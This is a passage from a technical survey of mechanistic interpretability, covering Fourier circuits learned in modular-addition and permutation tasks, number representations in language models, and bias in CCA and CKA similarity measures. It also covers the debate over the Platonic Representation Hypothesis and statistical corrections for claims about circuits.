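| Candidate answer | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=1$ and $2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

Every wave peaks at the right answer, but waves of different frequencies partly cancel elsewhere, so adding the second wave widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding waves matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, a single wave gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015.

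### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

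Nanda's group took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix across the 113 numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were present to any noticeable degree, and the rest of the network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. Each input thus becomes an angle, $\alpha = w_k a$ for the first and $\beta = w_k b$ for the second. The attention heads and the MLP then add the two angles using the identities

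$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The output weights contain $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ for every candidate $c$, which is enough to produce $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the score used in the modulo 7 example. If the five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 2.59.

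The identities predict that, in the activation direction that the output weights pair with $\cos(w_{14}c)$, the product of the two cosines and the product of the two sines should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. In each of the ten directions (one cosine and one sine for each frequency), the predicted term explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

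The ablations showed that the unexplained 5% did not improve the network's performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Restricting the MLP's output to the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Few circuits in language models have passed a test like this, in which the simplified version does better than the original over all possible inputs.

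Nanda and colleagues then turned two of the ablations into progress measures, which track the mechanism during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network built the general method, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

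As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda's group could not have known in advance which five frequencies to track, or predicted when the test loss would fall. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure, the "Fourier fraction", that an analyst can compute without knowing the frequencies, though the analyst still has to know that the network's task is to add. The fraction is the share of a hidden feature's variance that remains after averaging the feature over all input pairs with the same sum. A neuron that computes $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$ scores 0.5, because that product is an equal mixture of a wave in $a+b$ and a wave in $a-b$.

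### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found it was only one of several. They trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the Clock, but a version with constant attention weights did not. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so the embeddings alone would not have revealed the difference.

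The Clock has to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, which attention makes easy. Without it, the second network averaged the two points on the circle instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, much as one might identify a slice of pizza. This needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can supply because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The combination $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and this doubles the midpoint's angle to give the angle of the sum. The resulting score is

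$$\bigl|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\bigr|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With $k=1$, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, whereas the Pizza gives it 0.90 for the first sum and 0.22 for the second. With $k=2$, the Pizza gives 0.62 and 0.90, so a network that uses both circles can compensate for the low scores from each. The networks in the study also combined circles. The Pizza network was right on 33% of pairs with one circle and on 91% with three.

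When Zhong's group isolated one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. An analyst who had considered only the Clock would have had the wrong algorithm, even though 75% is within the 60 to 80% range that Barez and colleagues consider typical of circuits.

Zhong's group could make networks switch fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock by adjusting how much of the attention to keep. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers along lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for future work.

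### Two explanations of a network that combines permutations

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its elements. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks use the same method to combine elements in every group.

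They used group representations, which here means something different from a layer's pattern of activations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For modular addition the basic, or irreducible, representations are rotations of a plane, one for each frequency, so Fourier analysis is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

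$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock's score.

In a network trained on the 120 permutations of five items, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the product matrix of the larger one from the MLP activations raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks with different random seeds used different representations and different numbers of them, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general method is universal but the choice of representations is not.

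Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on the same task and found that almost every neuron responded to a shuffle with one of a few fixed values. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case in which each matrix is 1 or −1.

Suppose the first shuffle of a five-card deck moves the top card to position $j$, and the second moves whatever is in position $k$ to the bottom. The top card ends up at the bottom exactly when $j = k$. A neuron can test this by assigning the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the value for $k$ from the value for $j$. The result is zero if the card ends up at the bottom and non-zero otherwise. There are 25 combinations of starting and final position, and a network that tests all of them can identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that send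 a given card to a given place form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group within the group of all shuffles.

Stander's group proved that neurons of this kind also produce logits that correlate with the traces, so most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. They then looked for interventions that would distinguish the two accounts. A ReLU neuron can't tell a negative sum from zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. They replaced the ReLU with an absolute value in 128 trained networks, which should make the neurons' test cleaner if the coset account is right. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, though none of the networks had trained with that function. Reversing the sign of only one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it unchanged.

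*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that each earlier account had missed part of the structure. It reports that the representation matrices permute a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For the main representation of the 120 shuffles, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The neurons' fixed values come from projecting these vectors onto a line.

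Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer leads on each input. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the lead is bigger than the possible error, the real network must be right. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it invalid. For 45% of their networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Greenspan's group hope to have similar guarantees for large models, though even at this small scale more than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee.

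### Why training produces waves

Many algorithms fit the training data, and Levine asks which one training selects. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer for modular addition. It studies a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. For inputs $a$ and $b$, each neuron contributes $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the logit of answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the neuron's weights. The margin is the smallest lead in logit that the right answer has over any other answer across the dataset. When the penalty on the size of the weights is very small, the best solution approaches the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size.

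All input pairs play the same role in this task, so Morwani's group could replace the smallest lead with the average lead over all pairs. The useful part of each neuron's output is then the product $u_a v_b w_{a+b}$, and the Fourier transform splits the average of this product into a separate contribution from each frequency. Each contribution grows with the cube of the weights' size, but the budget limits the sum of their squares. A neuron that divides its budget equally between two frequencies achieves $2 \times (1/2)^{3/2}$, or about 71%, of what it would achieve with one, so the best neurons each use a single frequency.

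The theorem requires training on every pair and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. It also implies that the best network uses every frequency. For $p = 113$ there are 56 frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda's group studied used five. That transformer had a different architecture and was trained on only 30% of the pairs. The theorem gives a convincing reason for single-frequency neurons but does not explain why some networks use so few frequencies.

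Two later papers examine how training proceeds. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) considers a similar network in which each number is encoded as a rotated copy of one fixed pattern. The loss falls in steps separated by long plateaus, and the network learns one frequency at each step, starting with the strongest in the pattern. With ordinary tokens, every frequency is equally strong, and according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. This could explain why networks that differ only in their random seed learn different frequencies.

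### Numbers in language models

When a language model adds 36 and 59, the sum doesn't wrap around as it would in modular addition, but decimal digits still repeat as sums increase. In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition and found periodic components in its representations of numbers. The MLPs mainly used low-frequency components to estimate the size of the sum, while the attention layers mainly used high-frequency components to determine details such as whether it was odd or even. A model trained from scratch did much worse, but giving it the pretrained number embeddings largely closed the gap.

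In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They described each number's representation as a helix, with a linear part that grows with the number and circular parts with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle of period 100 gives the last two digits, 95. The linear part rules out 195. Patching in activations calculated from the fitted helix preserved much of the models' ability to add, which is evidence that the models use the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models combine two helices by something like the Clock, but they could not establish exactly how the MLPs do so. Nanda's group could write the corresponding step in their network as an identity and check it to within a few per cent.

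Lindsey's group found a related split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the same sum, some features determined that the answer ends in 5 and others estimated its size. The features for the last digit behaved like entries in a memorised addition table, which suggests that periodic number representations can be used by different algorithms.

*Assign and Add* (2026) tests a case between the toy task and a language model, in which a transformer must work out which numbers the variables in a problem stand for before adding them. One MLP neuron in the second layer matched the theoretical formula for a frequency of 11 almost perfectly, so the waves were still present despite the extra step.

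In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the waves run over the tokens of a text instead of over the values of numbers. Graph signal processing extends Fourier analysis to any network of linked points. At each layer, Bao's group linked every pair of tokens with a weight $W_{ij}$ equal to the average attention between them, then formed the Laplacian

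$$L = D - W,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the total weight at each token. The eigenvectors of $L$ serve as waves. For tokens linked in a ring with equal weights, they are the ordinary sines and cosines. A hidden state that varies little between strongly linked tokens consists mostly of low-frequency waves.

They mainly tested Llama 3.2 3B, giving it sequences of three-digit numbers. Some sequences were constant, some repeated with periods from 2 to 64, and others were chaotic. Simpler sequences produced more connected attention graphs and smoother hidden states, and the differences became clearer as the sequences got longer. The measures also distinguished between kinds of sequence on which the model made similar prediction errors. Phi-4 and SmolLM3, which come from other developers, showed the same broad trends.

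These measures describe how orderly the model's activity is, but they don't identify an algorithm. Many mechanisms would produce smooth hidden states on a constant sequence, because it repeats the same token. Attention also differs from one input to the next, so the waves change too, and an analyst cannot ablate a fixed set of frequencies as Nanda's group did.

### Whether the mathematics had to be known first

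Nanda's group could take a Fourier transform only because they knew the numbers' order, which the network was not given. If someone had replaced the 113 numbers with arbitrary symbols, an equivalent network would have learned the task just as well, but a Fourier transform over the symbols in alphabetical order would have shown nothing unusual.

Some of the structure would still have been visible to an analyst who didn't know the order of the symbols, because Zhong's group saw their circles simply by plotting the embeddings along the directions of greatest variance. The analyst could have read the order off such a circle and then taken the Fourier transform. Stander's group also found the coset neurons by plotting, when they saw that the activations clustered at a few values. But to interpret those values, they compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups of the 120 shuffles, which mathematicians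 had already catalogued. They report that the work was difficult even with access to every possible input, a complete set of waves for describing the network's functions, and a small model.

Number representations in language models are also a favourable case, because a period of 10 is an obvious pattern to look for. For most of what these models do, such as judging whether a speaker is sincere, no one has a list of candidate structures. Even for addition, where the list is complete, about two thirds of Zhong's successful one-layer networks had embeddings that did not fit the circular pattern.

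## Comparing two networks with multivariate statistics

Zhong's group could tell the Clock from the Pizza because they had a formula for each. Nobody has such formulas for most tasks, but analysts can still compare how two networks represent the same inputs. They cannot match neurons one by one, because a given neuron in one network has no counterpart in another. Statisticians have had methods for comparing unmatched sets of variables since the 1930s. Some of these methods give high scores to unrelated data when there are more neurons than inputs. Researchers now disagree about how much of the evidence that large models are becoming alike is due to this error.

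### Canonical correlation

The analyst runs both networks on the same $n$ inputs and records one layer from each. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and the analyst subtracts the average from each column. In 1936 Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis (CCA) for data of this kind. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly,

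$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\; Yv),$$

and then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Suppose one network has a neuron for surnames and a neuron for plurals, while the other has one neuron for the sum of those two signals and one for their difference. If the two signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no neuron in the first network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the second. But adding the second network's neurons recovers the surname signal and subtracting them recovers the plural signal, so both canonical correlations are 1.

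In 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues adapted CCA to deep learning as SVCCA, which first keeps only the directions in which each layer varies most, typically enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to them. They used it to follow layers during training and reported that those nearest the input stabilize first.

Multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix leaves the CCA score unchanged. Raghu's group considered this a strength, because the next layer starts with a matrix multiplication and could undo the change. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this invariance makes the score meaningless for wide layers. In the simplest case, there are as many neurons as inputs, and $X$ and $Y$ are both invertible. Then $A = X^{-1}Y$ is also invertible and $XA = Y$, so a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish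 $X$ from $Y$. The same holds whenever a layer has more neurons than there are inputs and the rows are linearly independent. CCA therefore needs more than 4,096 inputs to show anything about a layer with 4,096 neurons.

Their second objection, which also applies to narrow layers, is that CCA gives every direction equal weight, even though gradient descent tends to learn first along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks trained from different random seeds also resemble each other most in their high-variance directions. Because CCA ignores variance, it cannot distinguish two networks that agree in these directions from two that agree only in low-variance ones.

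### Comparing inputs instead of neurons

Kornblith's group proposed comparing the relations between inputs. The analyst takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each network, which gives two tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, however many neurons the networks have, so their entries match up. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats the tables as two long vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

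$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The CKA score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either representation or multiplying all of it by one number leaves the score unchanged, but other linear changes can alter it. Suppose both networks vary along the same two directions, but the first has nine times as much variance in direction one as in direction two, and the second has the reverse. CCA gives 1 because the directions are the same. CKA gives $(9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9)/(81 + 1)$, or 0.22.

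To compare the measures, Kornblith's group trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random seeds. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. Random guessing would pick the right layer about one time in ten.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
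| CCA, mean correlation | Any invertible linear change | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | Invertible changes that keep the same main directions | 9.9% |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear change in one of the two networks | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform rescaling | 99.3% |

The gap was much smaller for transformers. There every measure did better than chance, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA.

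CKA also helped diagnose a badly designed network. When Kornblith's group made an image classifier eight times deeper, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were nearly the same as the final layer. The group confirmed this by training a simple classifier on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### High scores for unrelated data

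CKA still makes sense when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, but its zero point moves. Suppose both representations are independent random noise with $p$ neurons, each with a variance of 1. An input's dot product with itself is about $p$, while its dot product with another input is as likely to be positive as negative and is typically about $\sqrt{p}$ in size. The sum of squares in each table is therefore about $np^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2p$ from everything else. When the analyst multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the diagonal ones still add up to about $np^2$. The score is then

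$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, two sets of pure noise score about 0.5. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons they score 0.8.

Real representations do not fill all their dimensions equally, so their chance level is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score after an analyst randomly re-pairs the inputs of the two networks:

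$$\frac{\sqrt{d_X\, d_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad d_X = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $d_X$ is the effective number of dimensions over which the variance is spread. If it is 20 for both networks, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is only 0.02, even if each layer has thousands of neurons.

Measured CKA can be too high even when two representations share a signal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that if such representations are noisy, their measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true value. Kornblith's group had reported that wider networks learn more similar representations, and this bias could produce part of such a trend.

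Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how the bias can mislead. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. Shuffling lowered the uncorrected score only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). After correction, the shuffled data scored zero, the correctly paired scans had a small positive score, and the MEG recordings showed no similarity to the classifiers. An analyst who used the uncorrected score without the shuffled control could have reported a match in both cases.

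Researchers in other fields already knew about this bias. Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which the statisticians Robert and Escoufier published in 1976. According to Murphy's group, Smilde and colleagues had worked out its approximate value for random matrices about a decade before Kornblith's paper. In 2007, Le Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator for the numerator of CKA. It removes the diagonal of each table, where the bias arises, and adjusts the remaining sums. Kornblith's group added this debiased version in an update to their paper, but researchers continued to publish results using uncorrected CKA.

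The correction gives an average of zero for randomly paired inputs, but it can still be biased for other true values, because a ratio of unbiased estimates can itself be biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a related distance that has an unbiased estimator. When the analyst records only some of the neurons, as neuroscientists do, debiased CKA can also be arbitrarily low for two perfectly aligned representations. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows this and offers a further correction. The problem matters less for language models, where an analyst can record every neuron.

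### Sensitivity, manipulation and shape

A measure can have the right zero point and still respond to the wrong changes. In 2021 Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt proposed testing whether a measure reacts to changes that affect a network's behaviour, such as its performance on a new kind of data, and stays steady under changes that don't. They tried changes such as deleting some of a layer's principal components or starting training from another random seed. Every measure had weaknesses, including CKA and CCA, but the Procrustes distance, a classical measure, did surprisingly well.

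MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that one can raise or lower CKA almost at will without changing what a network does, for instance by shifting a subset of the inputs in activation space. Suppose two networks represent 1,000 inputs identically, with the variance spread evenly over 20 directions. Moving a single input very far along a new direction in one network makes that input dominate the network's table, and CKA falls from 1 to below 0.01. The network's output need not change, because the next layer may ignore the new direction. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently, at least until the analyst has checked for outliers.

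The Procrustes distance comes from the statistics of shape, which treats two objects as having the same shape if they differ only in position, size and rotation. The analyst centres both representations, scales them to the same size, and finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings them closest together:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F .$$

In 2021 Alex Williams, Erin Kunz, Kornblith and colleagues built a family of "shape metrics" on this idea. Unlike many similarity scores, these obey the triangle inequality, so going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. Suppose network A varies only along one direction, C varies only along another, and B varies equally along both. CKA is 0.71 between B and each of the others and 0 between A and C. If the distance is 1 − CKA, the route through B totals 0.59 but the direct distance is 1, which violates the inequality.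 Using the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance fixes this, since each step is then 45 degrees and the direct distance is 90. The triangle inequality matters when researchers compare many networks, because several clustering and search methods rely on it.

All of these measures ignore a network's dynamics. For example, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that SVCCA and CKA grouped recurrent networks by architecture, even though the networks' fixed points were often arranged the same way across architectures.

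### The claim that large models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed each image and a language model processed its caption. For each pair, Huh's group found the ten nearest neighbours of the image among the other images and the ten nearest neighbours of the caption among the other captions, then counted the overlap:

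$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert .$$

$N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the sets of $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models. The score for each pair of models was the highest over all combinations of layers. Better language models had higher scores with vision models, and CKA showed a similar trend.

Gröger's group pointed out that larger models would score higher even without any convergence. They are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They are also deeper, so there are more pairs of layers to choose from (768 for a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model), and the best pair is more likely to score high by chance.

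Their null model was a random pairing of images and captions. They shuffled the captions, using the same order for every layer, recomputed all the layer scores and recorded the highest. After repeating this a few hundred times, they took the level that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed as a threshold $\tau$, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

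After calibration, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a higher raw score of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.70 becomes only 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely each measure tracked the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
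|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend of similarity increasing with capability weakened by about half or more when measured by CKA and the Procrustes distance. The trend in neighbour overlap remained because that measure's chance level is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 here, regardless of model width. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so there is still evidence of global similarity, but much weaker evidence that it grows with capability.

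Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to very small distances. By this measure, most pairs of models were no more alike than shuffled data. The same inputs were neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern between language models and models trained on video.

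### Disputes over the recalibration

Shi's group argue that the shuffled threshold can remove too much. The layer with the most effective dimensions tends to determine the threshold, and it may not be the layer where the two models are most alike. In the example above, suppose the threshold of 0.70 comes from one layer and the score of 0.75 from another, whose own threshold is 0.20. Calibrated with its own threshold, the second layer would score 0.69 instead of 0.17.

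They tested this on four families of language models, using rank correlations between model size and CKA. Calibration changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four families. On LLaMA-1, calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which they had not predicted. Calibration barely affected the trend in debiased CKA, whereas that trend disappeared in Gröger's results. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, but their evidence is limited because two of the families had only three sizes each.

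Data preparation can matter even more. Huh's group clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length one. Using this procedure, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ. When they scaled the vectors without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which survived Gröger's recalibration, can depend on how an analyst treats outliers.

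Vision and language models also share few nearest neighbours. In Shi's tests with ten neighbours, the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.091 on 256 images, or about one neighbour in eleven, and 0.0085 on 16,384 images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) had reported a similar collapse and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi's group attribute at least part of the drop to the fact that ten neighbours test finer distinctions in a larger set. Among 256 photographs, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might include most of the other animals, while among 16,384 they might all be dogs of the same breed. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, overlap stayed roughly constant. Even with ten neighbours, overlap fell more slowly than the level expected by chance, so it went from about twice that level to about 14 times.

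*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It tests for global agreement using minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest total length of links, and finds that the trees of different models converge. But such a tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours.

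A shuffled pairing also cannot separate learned similarity from similarity due to architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised language models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared patterns in the data, and rejects it as evidence of a common model of reality. This objection is weaker for comparisons between vision and language, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model have no input in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and kinds of data "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that the measures are inconsistent and that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to.

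Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the convergence claim until its proponents specify which differences to ignore. Requiring equal distances is too strict for models with different widths and objectives, but ignoring every invertible linear change is too lenient. Kornblith's group pointed out in 2019 that almost any two representations then count as identical if they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. The widest representations in Gröger's study had eight times as many dimensions as inputs.

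## Testing claims about circuits with statistical inference

Gröger's group shuffled captions to find out how similar two models can look by chance. Claims about the inside of a single network need similar checks. A researcher who reports that five attention heads carry out a task is making an estimate from a limited set of prompts. Some of those heads may have been selected by chance, and the researcher might have found different ones with other prompts or settings. Statisticians have good remedies for chance and small samples, but no general remedy when several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence, which can happen even in a network with fewer than ten neurons.

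### A dead salmon and 144 attention heads

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the task. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and if an analyst tests each one separately, some will seem to respond by chance.

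GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose a researcher ablates each head in turn and tests whether the effect on some behaviour differs from zero. The p-value of a test is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect is zero, and researchers commonly report effects with p-values below 0.05. At that threshold, the researcher should expect 144 × 0.05, or about 7, false positives even if no head affects the behaviour. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, which is over 99.9%.

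The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head now needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The probability of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The price is that real but modest effects often fail. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient rule, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported heads. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

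$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha ,$$

and reports the first $k$ heads. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that expected share is at most 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Suppose a researcher tests 144 heads. The six smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0011, 0.0016 and 0.004, seven more lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and the rest are larger. Without a correction, the researcher would report 13 heads. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five, because the fifth p-value, 0.0016, is below 5 × 0.05/144 ≈ 0.0017 and every later value is above its own threshold. Bonferroni keeps only the two with p-values below 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035.

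Under the Bonferroni correction, an effect must be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2, which takes roughly 3.3 times as many prompts. Researchers can usually generate these. But removing almost any head changes the output slightly, so with enough prompts nearly every head will pass even a strict test of whether its effect is zero. A more useful test compares the effect with the one found in a null model, where the claimed structure is absent.

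### Findings that appear with random weights

One possible null model is the same network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an older Google language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level. A correction for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations. But a probe trained on the activations did better than guessing, because a random network still gives each word its own vector, and the probe can learn that the pattern for "excellent" goes with good reviews.

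To find out what training adds, Méloux's group apply the same method to $B$ networks with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

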